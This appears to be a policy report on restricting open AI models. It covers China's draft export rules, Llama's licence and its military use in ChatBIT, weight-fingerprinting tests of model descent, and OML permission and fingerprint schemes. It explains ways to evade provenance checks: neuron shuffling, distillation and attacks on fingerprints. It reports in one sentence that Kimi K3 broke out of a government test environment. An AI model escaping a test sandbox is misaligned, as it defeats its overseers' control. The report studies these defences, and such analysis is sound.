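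In Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, the Stanford researcher Graham Webster suggested watching for two signs of government intervention: laboratories closing models they would previously have published, and open models with government-required limits. By mid-November there was some evidence of both, but it was not clear that the government was responsible.

Alibaba made Qwen4-Max generally available on 16 November, the day after public comments on the draft closed. It kept the weights private but said it would publish smaller Qwen4 models. Alibaba had also kept Qwen 3 Max closed, although *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the closed release with earlier Qwen flagships. In January, Chinese media reported a dispute between Alibaba engineers, who argued for full release, and managers, who were more concerned about API revenue.

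Alibaba then withheld the strongest version of Qwen 3.6. It resumed publishing its largest models with Qwen 3.8, while seeking a share of the revenue from outside companies that hosted them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the Qwen 3.6 decision was probably commercial, because Alibaba runs a large cloud business and can sell other services to customers who come for the model. The same motive could explain Alibaba's handling of Qwen4-Max. The draft may have strengthened that motive, since selling hosted access would need no licence, but Alibaba's commercial reasons are older and better documented.

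Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November and promised to publish the weights later. According to Sunil and Baptista, in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, the company limited the model's cybersecurity training to defensive work such as finding and fixing flaws, and left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. In October, Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba also filtered offensive cyber material out of some of Qwen4-Max's training data.

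In a Bloomberg report of 17 November, Ding and Anderson connect these changes with the proposed export ban on AI hacking tools. The draft gives developers a reason to make the changes. Automatic licences are available only for restricted technologies, so a developer could not lawfully publish a model that officials classed as a prohibited hacking tool.

But Tencent probably chose Hy4's training material before the announcement, because it released the model only 19 days later. If officials influenced that choice, they probably did so in private. The companies also had their own safety reasons. CrowdStrike, an American security company, said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, and Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government test environment. Z.ai had reviewed the security risks of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their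 systems before publishing the weights in August, two months before the draft. Removing hacking skills also doesn't restrict foreign developers in particular, because Chinese users get the same weights.

### What Beijing may want

ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models, chip designs and computing clusters are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. This explains why the draft covers training methods and source code, which Chinese laboratories usually keep private even when they publish weights. But anyone can study published weights, so it doesn't explain why the ministry would approve open releases automatically.

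The ministry justifies the draft rules on security grounds, saying that criminals or other hostile groups could use some of these technologies against essential infrastructure, defence or government systems. That fits the bans on AI hacking tools and on models trained on core data, but a model can cross the two-trillion-parameter threshold without posing any such danger. Official thinking also links security to protecting intellectual property, which Xi Jinping said in 2020 was a matter of national security.

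Others see the draft as a bargaining tool. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary, argues that China now has technologies other countries need and can use them to respond to American limits on chips. Beijing has used the catalogue similarly for rare earths and battery materials. The ministry denies that the revision targets any country. Models would give Beijing less leverage than minerals, because a factory needs new supplies of gallium, while a foreign team can keep using a downloaded model indefinitely. Beijing could threaten to withhold only future models.

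Thorbecke's *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* interprets the proposal as a warning that Beijing can stop exports of open models, although it isn't doing so now. This explanation fits the draft best, because the ministry would learn which companies were exporting advanced models and gain a procedure for refusing permission, while promising to approve open releases for now.

The draft also resembles a plan that the legal scholar Chen Bing presented in May, at a roundtable convened by the Supreme People's Court. He proposed simple registration for basic open models, security reviews and export controls for frontier ones, and little or no open release for technology that affects national security. If licences were automatic, the draft would treat frontier models more leniently than his plan does.

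Beijing has good reasons to keep that leniency for now. Cheung and Wang argue that open models let developers around the world improve Chinese technology, which partly makes up for China's shortage of computing power. Open models also help Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to the leading models. Webster expects officials to restrict releases only if security risks they cannot otherwise reduce outweigh these benefits. A serious cyberattack using a Chinese model, or evidence that such a model had helped someone develop a biological weapon, might change their minds.

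### Status after the consultation

The consultation closed on 15 November 2026. Two days later Ding and Anderson still described the rules as a draft, and the ministries had apparently published no final version by 20 November. Until they do, companies must continue to register exports.

The previous revision took a little over six months from consultation to taking effect. According to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, the ministry opened the consultation on 2 January 2025. It issued the final text on 15 July in *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025), and the changes took effect the same day. At that pace, the licences for frontier models would begin in late April 2027, possibly without further notice.

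## Llama's licence, and how a breach would be proved

A licence lets a developer choose whom to exclude much more precisely than export law does. The owner of the rights in a model can allow some uses and forbid others, exclude a whole country, and exempt parties it chooses. No government has to approve the terms. But the developer has to find out about a breach, prove it, and get someone to act on it.

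### What Llama's terms forbade

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 under its own licence. Subject to some conditions, anyone could alter the model and sell products built on it without paying Meta. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, which Meta could refuse. This condition applied to Tencent and ByteDance as well as Google and Apple, so it came closer than any other term to excluding Meta's strongest rivals. The licence (Meta, 2023) also required users to obey trade law and to include a copy of the terms whenever they passed the model on.

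Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which was separate from the licence, listed forbidden purposes that included military use, espionage and the nuclear industry. Anyone who used the model agreed to the policy by doing so. Neither document excluded Chinese developers as such. In January 2025 DeepSeek openly published two models that it had fine-tuned from Llama.

Meta also tried to control who got the files. It gave the weights of the first Llama, announced in February 2023, only to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. About a week later someone posted a link to a full copy on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices to some of the sites that spread the copy, but the weights stayed in circulation.

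For later versions, Meta required people to fill in a form before they could download the files. On Hugging Face, the form collected the applicant's name, date of birth, country and employer, and recorded their location from their internet address. Someone willing to lie could get past most of this. They could also avoid the form, because the licence let anyone who had the files pass them on, and other organisations have posted their own copies of models such as *Llama 3.2 1B*.

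According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the company cannot see what people do with a downloaded model unless they publish the results or send them to Meta. It therefore depends on others to report breaches, and gives an e-mail address for reports.

### The military chatbot built on Llama

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers tied to China's military had built a tool called ChatBIT on a Llama model (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). A paper by six researchers from three institutions described the tool. Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to gather intelligence and answer military questions, and hoped to use it later for planning and command decisions.

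The researchers probably used the first Llama, which Meta had released for non-commercial research only. Pomfret and Pang call the model Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, five months before Llama 2 came out. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) also calls it Llama 2, but cites the paper on the first Llama and gives that model's training total of one trillion tokens. If the researchers did use the first Llama, they either got it by applying to Meta or used a leaked copy.

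The researchers added only 100,000 military dialogue records. If the records averaged 500 tokens, training on them once took about 3.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 1/20,000 of the compute used in the original training. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called that amount of data a drop in the ocean and questioned what it could have achieved.

There is little evidence that ChatBIT performed well. The ChatBIT paper compared it with Vicuna-13B, another model fine-tuned from Llama, using BLEU and ROUGE, which count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. A model can therefore raise its score by picking up the style of military writing. The paper also included a few sample answers, among them answers to a question about the US Army Research Laboratory that ChatBIT got right and Vicuna got wrong. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the paper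 did not specify whether anyone had put it into service.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model* put ChatBIT at around 90 per cent of GPT-4's performance. That figure comes from a claim about Vicuna. Its developers used GPT-4 as the judge and reported that Vicuna reached 90 per cent of the quality of ChatGPT, which is older and weaker than GPT-4.

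There were other projects like ChatBIT. Researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, which raised the reward score by 25 to 31 per cent in one simulation. Researchers at the arms manufacturer NORINCO studied using Llama 2 to control simulated troops. Llama's terms did not stop military researchers from experimenting with it. However, the experiments seem to have been modest, and the researchers did not depend on Meta, because Alibaba had released a Qwen model of about the same size in September 2023.

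Meta told Reuters that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its policy. It also played down the Llama model involved, calling it outdated. A licensor can make exceptions to its own terms whenever it likes, and three days after the report Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama despite the military ban (Fortune, 2024).

In principle Meta could also have ended the researchers' licence, demanded that they delete the model, and sued, though Cheung calls such licence restrictions "paper tigers". Llama 2's licence sends disputes to courts in California, and an institute of the Chinese military has little reason to obey their judgments. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights, since no person wrote the numbers. If it doesn't, Meta would have to rely on contract law, and someone who got the files from a third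 party could deny having agreed to the licence.

### Licences that exclude whole territories

Meta and Tencent have released models under terms that exclude whole countries. Meta's exclusion applied to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Tencent's is in the licence for its image model, Hunyuan Image 3.0 (Tencent, 2025).

| | Llama 3.2 and 4, multimodal models | Hunyuan Image 3.0 |
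|---|---|---|
| Excluded territory | European Union | European Union, Britain, South Korea |
| What decides | where a person lives or a company has its main office | where the use takes place |
| Finished products | Europeans may use products that contain the model | nobody may use the model or its outputs there |
| Staff of outside companies | may work with the model in the EU | may not use it in the territory |
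| Courts | California | Hong Kong |

Tencent's terms for its Hunyuan models are much stricter. They forbid military use and any use of the outputs to improve another company's model, and they treat a model distilled from Hunyuan as a derivative subject to the same licence. If a user breaks the terms and Tencent ends the licence, the user must delete the model.

Both companies seem to have excluded territories because of data protection law, not to hold back European or Korean AI laboratories. Slator's *Llama 3.2 Launch* attributes Meta's exclusion to concerns about the EU's law, and the three territories Tencent excludes all have strict laws of that kind. A company that forbids use in a territory can argue that it never offered its model there.

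Meta backed its clause with a technical block on access from the EU, according to a Hugging Face notice recorded in Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*. People in the EU could still get the files through a server elsewhere or from someone else's copy. Those most likely to obey had something to lose or did not want to break the rules. In *Hunyuan License?*, a forum post from the EU, Arunderan asks whether they may publish videos made with Tencent's model or should not use the model at all.

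An American licence that excluded China would probably have a similarly uneven effect. A Chinese company with American customers, investors or cloud contracts would have reason to comply, or at least to hide a breach, while a state laboratory with none of these would have little to fear.

Both companies later released new models under freer terms. On 6 July 2026 Tencent released Hy3 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows use anywhere and for any purpose (Willison, 2026, in *tencent/Hy3*). VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* reports that geographical limits on the preview version had hindered its adoption. Tencent now offers Hy3 through a partner in South Korea, one of the territories it had excluded.

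Meta followed in August with Muse Glimmer, a smaller model for personal computers, also under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The Chinese military can use it without breaching the licence. Meta was trying to win developers back from Chinese models that came with few conditions, and restrictive terms would have made that harder. Some other projects, including the research collaboration BigScience, have kept licences that forbid harmful uses.

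### Proving descent from the weights

A licence is of little use if nobody can show that a model descends from the licensed one. Developers who upload a model to Hugging Face can name the model they started from, but nobody checks. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which over 60 per cent of models documented no parent.

The weights are better evidence. Training starts from random numbers, so two developers who train the same design separately end up with unrelated weights. Fine-tuning changes existing weights only slightly. A tester can treat each model's weights as a long list of numbers and calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir got 0.998 when they compared Mistral 7B with a compressed copy of itself, and 0.003 when they compared it with an unrelated model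 of the same shape.

This natural fingerprint is easy to disguise. The order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so a developer can shuffle them and adjust the connections to match without changing the model's behaviour. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, did this to fine-tuned versions of four well-known models, and the cosine similarity to the originals fell by more than 93 per cent.

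Their own test is immune to shuffling. Part of each layer multiplies its input by one matrix, W_in, and later by another, W_out. Shuffling the neurons replaces W_in with PW_in and W_out with W_outPᵀ, where P is the matrix that reorders them. Since PᵀP is the identity matrix I, the product is unchanged:

M = (W_outPᵀ)(PW_in) = W_outW_in

Training makes M somewhat similar to the identity matrix in every model of this type, related or not. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract that shared part,

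R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

where tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries and d is its width. They calculate the cosine similarity between the two models' versions of R in each layer, and the average over all layers is the score. These are the results for public models compared with Llama-2-7B:

| Model | Relation to Llama-2-7B | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | fine-tuned from it | 0.996 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | fine-tuned from it | 0.995 |
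| CodeLlama-7B | trained further, mostly on code | 0.336 |
| Seven models of the same design | trained independently | 0.0004 or less |

Four of the seven independent models are Chinese: two from Baichuan, one from InternLM and one called Yi. Their developers used an architecture like Llama's but trained their own weights, and the test correctly classified them as independent.

CodeLlama shows that further training weakens the signal. Meta trained it on 500 billion more tokens, the same amount as in the earlier example of continued pretraining. Its score fell by two thirds but was still hundreds of times higher than any independent model's.

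The test's formal guarantee is much weaker than one might infer from those numbers. Two models count as related if their score exceeds that of every independent model in the comparison. With n independent models, the chance of a false alarm is guaranteed to be at most 1/(n + 1), which is one in eight for seven models. The gap in scores is so large that a coincidence looks far less likely than that, but too few independently trained models of any one design exist to prove it statistically.

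The test also requires both models to have the same depth and width, and it does not show which model was derived from the other. A developer can try to remove the signal through further training. In a small network, lowering the score to the threshold reduced performance by 1.5 per cent, and getting it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12 per cent. Nobody knows how much performance a large language model would lose, but a laboratory with its own computing cluster could test this.

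Bin Adil and Aamir's tool combines several such signals and reads only a small sample of each file, so it can check a model in about two minutes. In its main test, it picked the right parent from eight candidates for all 13 models. It made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. But the true rate of false matches could still be almost 3 per cent, even if those pairs were independent, and that would produce many wrong accusations if someone scanned thousands of models.

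The tool can also estimate how much each parent model contributed to a merged model. A merge is roughly a weighted sum of its parents, so the tool looks for the proportions that best reproduce the merged weights. For a model mixed in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It needs a list of possible parents. It also failed to match SOLAR-10.7B to its parent because SOLAR's developers had increased the number of layers from 32 to 48.

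### Did Huawei's Pangu descend from Qwen?

In July 2025 a little-known group calling itself the Honest AGI community accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had presented Pangu as its own work, trained on its own Ascend chips.

The accusation in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) rests on a simple measurement. Each layer of a language model has four matrices for attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to each other. For each matrix, Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the weights, which measures how widely they are spread. This gave them four curves per model, showing how the spread changes from the first layer to the last. They then rescaled the curves and calculated how closely those of different models correlated.

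The four correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B ranged from 0.867 to 0.973, with an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models that Yoon and colleagues compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model and Qwen2.5-14B is not, so they suggested that Huawei had used upcycling, in which a developer copies parts of an ordinary model to make the expert sub-networks and then continues training. They found that a known case of upcycling within the Qwen family had also preserved the curves.

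Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim, saying that it had not made the model by further training another company's model and that it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. The group's online analysis soon disappeared. Bin Adil and Aamir note that no neutral party could rerun the calculations during the dispute.

The similarity is striking but falls well short of proof. Yoon and colleagues compared how widely the weights were spread, which is much less specific than comparing the weights themselves. Developers who use similar designs and training methods might produce similar curves. Some pairs within the Qwen family had correlations as high as 0.9, and models of different sizes in that family need not descend from one another, even though they share a developer and a recipe. A dozen models are too few to show how often unrelated ones reach 0.927.

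Huawei's reported training total makes the accusation harder to assess. Pangu uses 16 billion parameters per token, so training it on 13 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly four fifths of the compute Alibaba needed for Qwen2.5-14B. A company that used that much compute would have saved little by starting from Qwen. Yoon and colleagues conclude that their fingerprint survives even training this long. Huawei may also have trained for less than it reported, or the curves may match for another reason.

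Building Huawei's model from Qwen2.5-14B would not in itself have been a breach either, because Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone build on it as long as they keep the required notices. Huawei's offence would have been leaving out the notices and misdescribing its work. Yoon and colleagues also wrote that core contributors were probably aware of misconduct, but comparing weights cannot establish that.

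Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst mistake a tool like theirs can make. Their tool therefore reports only that weights are "statistically consistent" with descent, shows how unrelated models score, and gives no verdict in doubtful cases. Thakur and Khoury likewise warn that their score is not a legal finding and needs to be checked against release records and other evidence.

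### Who would act on a match

Public embarrassment can lead developers to withdraw a model without a court case. In June 2024 users noticed that Llama3-V, a model by students at Stanford, closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from the Chinese start-up ModelBest and Tsinghua University. Both models could read characters from ancient bamboo strips, using data that the Chinese team had labelled itself and never published, and they made the same mistakes. The students apologised and withdrew their model within days. They cared about their reputation among other researchers, and they lived in a country where ModelBest could have sued them.

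Customers can act too, as South Korea did when it dropped Naver from its national AI programme over borrowed components. The government had its own reason to object, because the programme's purpose was to develop a Korean model. A Chinese military buyer has no comparable reason to reject a model for violating an American company's terms.

A lawsuit would be most useful against a company that does business in the developer's country, where a judge can award damages or stop sales. Alibaba could sue Huawei in China, and Meta could sue an American start-up in California. But the foreign laboratories that a government most wants to exclude often have the fewest assets within the court's reach.

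All of these weight tests also require the suspect's weights. If a company offers its model only as a hosted service, outsiders can only query it. The owner of a released model can prepare for this by planting a fingerprint, a secret question that only that model and its descendants answer in a particular way. Without a fingerprint, similar behaviour proves little, because a model distilled from another imitates its answers without inheriting its weights. In Thakur and Khoury's experiments, distilled models scored about 0.002, no higher than unrelated ones. A judge might order a company to hand over its weights, but would first want evidence that the claim was plausible.

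Outsiders cannot query a model that is used only inside a military network. Reuters learned of ChatBIT because the model's developers described it in an academic paper and named Llama as its base.

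## OML: open weights that need the owner's permission to work

Meta's policy banned military use of Llama, but nothing in the weights stopped the researchers behind ChatBIT from running them. In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) proposed a model that anyone could download and run on their own computers, but that would give good answers only if the owner had approved the question. The group came from Princeton, two other American universities and the Sentient Foundation, which works on decentralised AI. OML stands for "open-access, monetizable and loyal", where "loyal" means that the model works only for purposes its owner allows.

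The owner of such a model could exclude a target developer by refusing its requests, and everyone else could keep using the model. So far nobody has built one of useful size. The group did build a weaker system, OML 1.0, in which the model works without permission and the owner tries to catch companies that fail to ask for it.

### The permission token

A user who wants to put a question x to an OML model first computes h(x), a short code derived from the question, and sends the code to the owner. If the owner approves, it uses a secret key k to compute a permission token

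p = σ(h(x), k)

where σ is a signing function. The user then runs the model at home on the question and the token together. Because the owner computed the token from h(x), it doesn't work for any other question.

Cheng and colleagues judge a design by three numbers. With a valid token, the model's answers may differ from the original model's by at most a small amount, ε_utility. Without one, they must differ by more than a larger amount, ε_robust. The protection may add at most ε_overhead in extra computing.

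The code h(x) can hide the question, so a hospital could get approval without showing patient data to anyone. But an owner who cannot read the question can judge a request only by who is asking and how often. The owner could refuse a Chinese laboratory that applied under its own name, but could not tell whether an approved customer was asking about military planning or passing the answers on.

The security requirements assume an attacker who has the whole file, can inspect and change any part of it, and has already obtained N approved answers. Extraction resistance means that this attacker cannot produce a copy that works without tokens. A copy is tested by checking whether its answer to a new question falls within ε_utility of the original's. Forgery resistance means that the attacker cannot make a token that works for a new question. Both requirements assume the attacker has limited computing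 time, and a national laboratory might exceed that limit.

### Why a simple check fails

The obvious design puts a check in front of an ordinary model. The program verifies the token's digital signature and runs the model only if the signature is valid. Because the file contains the complete weights, an attacker can delete the check or load the weights into another program without having to break the signature.

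A developer can make this harder by mixing the check into the model's arithmetic. Many neural networks contain a step that turns negative numbers into zero, written max(x, 0). In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, the developer changes it to max(x, 1 − v), where v is 1 if the token is valid and 0 if it is not. The step works as before with a valid token, but without one it turns every number below 1 into 1, and the errors spread from layer to layer. An attacker who finds out what v does can restore the original model by setting v permanently to 1.

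The developer can also obfuscate the program, scrambling it so that the checks are hard to find. Companies already protect commercial software this way, and it barely slows the model down. Cheng and colleagues expect a dedicated team of reverse engineers to eventually defeat even advanced obfuscation, and they recommend it mainly to deter less skilled attackers.

### Three theorems

Cheng and colleagues first prove that perfect protection is impossible. An attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited approved answers could ask every possible question and record the answers in a table that would replace the model. If there are too many questions to list, the attacker can train a copy on a large enough sample of questions and answers.

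They next prove that a much stronger kind of program obfuscation, called indistinguishability obfuscation, would be enough. It rewrites programs so that if two of them are the same size and do the same thing, nobody with realistic computing power can tell which one a rewritten version came from. The owner would apply it to the simple program that checks a token and then runs the model. Forging a token would then require forging the digital signature, which cryptographers consider infeasible.

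The argument against extraction is less complete. Cheng and colleagues reason that a method for cutting out the check must also work on any other version of the same program, including one in which the check and the model are inseparable. They assume that such a version exists and that the method would fail on it, which is close to what they need to prove. A more careful construction might fill this gap. The gap matters little in practice, because this kind of obfuscation is far too slow for a large model, and they use it only to argue that OML is possible in principle.

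The last theorem concerns an attacker who pays for approved answers and trains a copy on them. The copy will probably be accurate once the number of answers N reaches

N ≥ C (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where ε is the average error the attacker will accept, δ is the chance of ending up with a worse copy, d measures how complicated the model's behaviour can be, and C is a constant. Halving the error takes about four times as many answers. The owner therefore has to stop issuing tokens before a customer reaches N, and has to recognise when several customers are really one.

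This formula can't give a useful limit for a real language model, because the constant is unknown and d is very hard to estimate. Staying under such a limit also wouldn't guarantee safety, since an attacker who chooses questions cleverly may need fewer answers than one who picks them at random.

Even a flawless OML model could be distilled by training a copy on its approved answers. Its excludability ratio therefore could not exceed the compute needed to distill it divided by the compute needed to train it from scratch.

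### Running a model on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption would let an owner publish the weights in a form nobody else can read. Anyone can calculate with the encrypted numbers without decrypting them. For example, multiplying the encrypted forms of 3 and 5 gives an encrypted 15. Fully homomorphic encryption allows additions and multiplications in any number and order, which is enough to run a neural network.

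To use homomorphic encryption for OML, the owner encrypts the weights and publishes them with a public key. The user encrypts a question with that key, runs the encrypted model on it and gets an encrypted answer. Only the owner has the secret key, so the user sends the answer back with a permission token, and the owner decrypts the answer. The weights stay encrypted throughout. To read them, an attacker would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers have studied for years and believe to be infeasible.

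The owner would still have to be careful about what it decrypts. The weights and the answers are encrypted with the same key, so a user could send the owner a block of encrypted weights and pass it off as an answer. With typical settings, one encrypted block holds 32,768 numbers, so about 245,000 requests would reveal a whole model of 8 billion parameters. To prevent this, the owner could demand proof that each block came from running the model. Cheng and colleagues mention a proof of usage but treat it as optional.

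The larger problem is speed. Encryption turns each list of numbers into much larger mathematical objects, which can be multiplied only a limited number of times before the computer must refresh them in a slow operation called bootstrapping. The computer also has to approximate functions such as square roots and exponentials with long sums and products. Cheng and colleagues put the slowdown at 1,000 to 100,000 times. A press report that Slashdot reposted in March 2026 gives a similar range of thousands to tens of thousands.

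Recent systems are faster but still within that range. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) reported that one H100, a leading Nvidia data-centre chip of 2022, took 366 seconds to process an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut this to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Without encryption, an H100 needs at least 5 milliseconds for the same prompt, because it must read about 16 gigabytes of weights from memory at 3.35 terabytes per second. The best encrypted version on one chip is therefore up to about 20,000 times slower than the unencrypted one.

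Those times cover only processing the prompt. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, and *Cachemir* (2026) reports 1.61 minutes per token for the same Llama model. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take more than 13 hours. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) projects about 26 minutes per token for bootstrapping alone. Both figures are for a model with 8 billion parameters, while the largest open models of 2026 had more than two trillion.

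An OML model would probably be slower still, because its weights must be encrypted. Researchers developed these systems to hide a customer's prompt from a cloud company, and Fan and colleagues' server holds the weights unencrypted. With encrypted weights, the computer would have to multiply encrypted numbers by other encrypted numbers after the first layer, which takes more work than multiplying them by unencrypted ones.

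Special chips may reduce the slowdown. According to Tom's Hardware, Intel says its Heracles demonstration chip does encrypted arithmetic 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core server processor. Its advantage over the graphics chips used for the times above is probably much smaller, because in *Cachemir*, moving from ordinary processors to graphics chips already made most encrypted operations 100 to 1,000 times faster.

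Cheng and colleagues also suggest protecting only part of the model, by encrypting it or running it in a sealed chip, and scrambling the rest. An attacker would unscramble the rest and then buy enough answers to train a replacement for the protected part. The attack would cost the price per answer times the number of answers, plus the cost of training. The owner can raise the price, but that also drives away universities and start-ups, which can afford less than a state-backed laboratory.

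### OML 1.0: deposits and secret test queries

OML 1.0 no longer requires a token for the model to work. Instead, it uses a contract to make companies pay for the model, and planted fingerprints to check that they do. The owner plants the fingerprints by fine-tuning the model until it gives a chosen response to each secret query and otherwise behaves as before. The group's code for this has been public since 2024, judging by the references in *Training AI to be Loyal* (2025).

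The system then works as follows.

1. A company that wants to offer the model to customers signs a licence and pays a deposit. It receives a copy of the weights with fingerprints in it.
2. Whenever a customer sends a query, the company passes it to the owner's platform, which records the use and returns a signed permission.
3. Testers pose as customers and send the company secret queries.
4. If the company's service gives a secret response and the platform has no record of a permission for that query, the company loses its deposit.

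Cheng and colleagues call this "next-day security", because the owner finds out about a breach only after it has happened.

Suppose a company skips the permission for a share a of its queries, chosen at random. Each test then has a chance a of exposing it, and the chance that n tests expose it at least once is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If the company skips permission for 10 per cent of its queries, the owner has about a 99 per cent chance of catching it with 44 tests, since the probability of missing it every time is 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 1 per cent. If the company skips only 1 per cent, the owner needs 459 tests for the same confidence.

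The deposit also has to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the company could save $1 million by cheating and has a 99 per cent chance of losing its deposit, a deposit of slightly more than $1 million is enough. This deters a business that wants to make money, but a military laboratory might accept the loss.

The platform also has to guard against dishonest testers, who could warn the company about a test or claim to have received a secret response without sending the query. It therefore gives each tester different queries and doesn't tell them the right responses. As long as one tester is honest and has enough queries, the scheme can still catch a cheating company.

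### How many fingerprints a model can hold

The owner can use each fingerprint only once, because the company sees the query and can block it afterwards, so a model needs many fingerprints. Cheng and colleagues planted 1,024 in Mistral-7B, a French open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, and it still did nearly as well as the original on standard tests. Planting them took about an hour on four small graphics chips.

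They then fine-tuned the models on 50,000 ordinary instructions, as a company might to adapt a model to its business, and counted the fingerprints that still worked.

| Fingerprints planted | Still working after fine-tuning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63 | 98% |
| 256 | 254 | 99% |
| 1,024 | 712 | 70% |
| 2,048 | 962 | 47% |
| 4,096 | 1,049 | 26% |
| 8,192 | 1,171 | 14% |

Planting 8,192 fingerprints instead of 1,024 left the owner with only about 460 more that worked. These losses also weaken each test, because the owner doesn't know which fingerprints have survived. With 1,024 planted, a company that skips permission for 10 per cent of its queries has about a 7 per cent chance of failing any one test. To be 99 per cent sure of catching it, the owner would need 64 tests, instead of the 44 needed if every fingerprint survived, and could run that check 16 times before using up the fingerprints.

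Companies also often add their own instructions to a customer's query, such as to answer cheerfully or discuss only the weather. Across ten such instructions, the fingerprints in Mistral-7B worked only 62 per cent of the time on average. Training the fingerprints with varied instructions raised this to 99 per cent but reduced the model's average test score from 0.55 to 0.46. A gentler version of the training reduced the score only to 0.50, and 94 per cent of the fingerprints worked. The extra training did not reduce the score of the version of Mistral-7B that its developer had already trained to follow instructions.

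Later work greatly increased the number of fingerprints a model can hold. OML 1.0 made models answer normal-sounding queries with random English words, which damaged the models because such answers were so unlikely. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, chose responses that were unusual but still made sense. They skipped the most likely next tokens, which together had 80 per cent of the probability, and picked a response from the three ranked just below them. This let them plant 24,576 fingerprints in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with little loss of quality. When they planted 8,192, more than 60 per cent survived fine-tuning on the same kind of instructions, compared with 14 per cent in OML 1.0.

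An unrelated model might give the same sensible response by chance, so a single match proves little. By Nasery and colleagues' formula, if the owner accuses a model only after more than 50 matches in 100 tests, the chance of accusing an unrelated model is at most 0.4 per cent.

If each copy of the model had its own fingerprints, companies with different copies could also compare answers and refuse any query on which the copies disagreed. Nasery and colleagues therefore gave each fingerprint to a random selection of copies. In a simulation with 2,048 copies and three cheating companies, they almost always identified at least one of the three when each copy carried about 500 or more fingerprints.

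In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), nearly all the fingerprinted models with 3 or 7 billion parameters kept their fingerprints after fine-tuning. The experiment covered only ten versions of each model, and the fine-tuning was ordinary, with no attempt to remove the fingerprints.

A company that wants to avoid detection can do more than fine-tune the model. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025), co-written by several of the researchers behind OML, describes attacks that defeated the checks of ten published fingerprinting methods, including the one that chooses unusual but sensible responses. The attacks evaded most of the methods completely and left the models useful to customers. The detection formula therefore applies to a company that skips payments but otherwise runs the model normally. If a company actively hides its use of the model,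 the chance of detection could be close to zero even after hundreds of tests.

### A developer that signs nothing

OML 1.0 assumes the company using the model has signed a licence, paid a deposit and opened its service to the public. A target developer need not do any of this. If the owner posts the weights openly, the developer can download them. If the owner gives them only to licensed companies, the developer needs just one of those companies to leak its copy, as someone did with the first Llama. The model runs equally well without a permission, so the developer can ignore the platform.

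If the developer uses the model only on its own premises, testers cannot query it, so the number of tests n is zero. The chance of detection is then 1 − (1 − a)⁰ = 0, however many fingerprints the model contains. The developer also has the complete weights, so the excludability ratio is zero.

A developer that later sells access to the model would be easier to catch. Testers could query its service and might learn from the fingerprints which licensed company had leaked the copy. The owner could keep that company's deposit, but it would hold no deposit from the developer and would have to take the developer to court. The developer could also distill the model into a new one and offer that to the public instead. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this might remove the fingerprints without reducing quality, though it takes more computing than fine-tuning.

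They also say that OML 1.0 makes a model open and lets its owner charge for it, but doesn't make it loyal. They point to research on safeguards that survive further training as a possible way to make it loyal.

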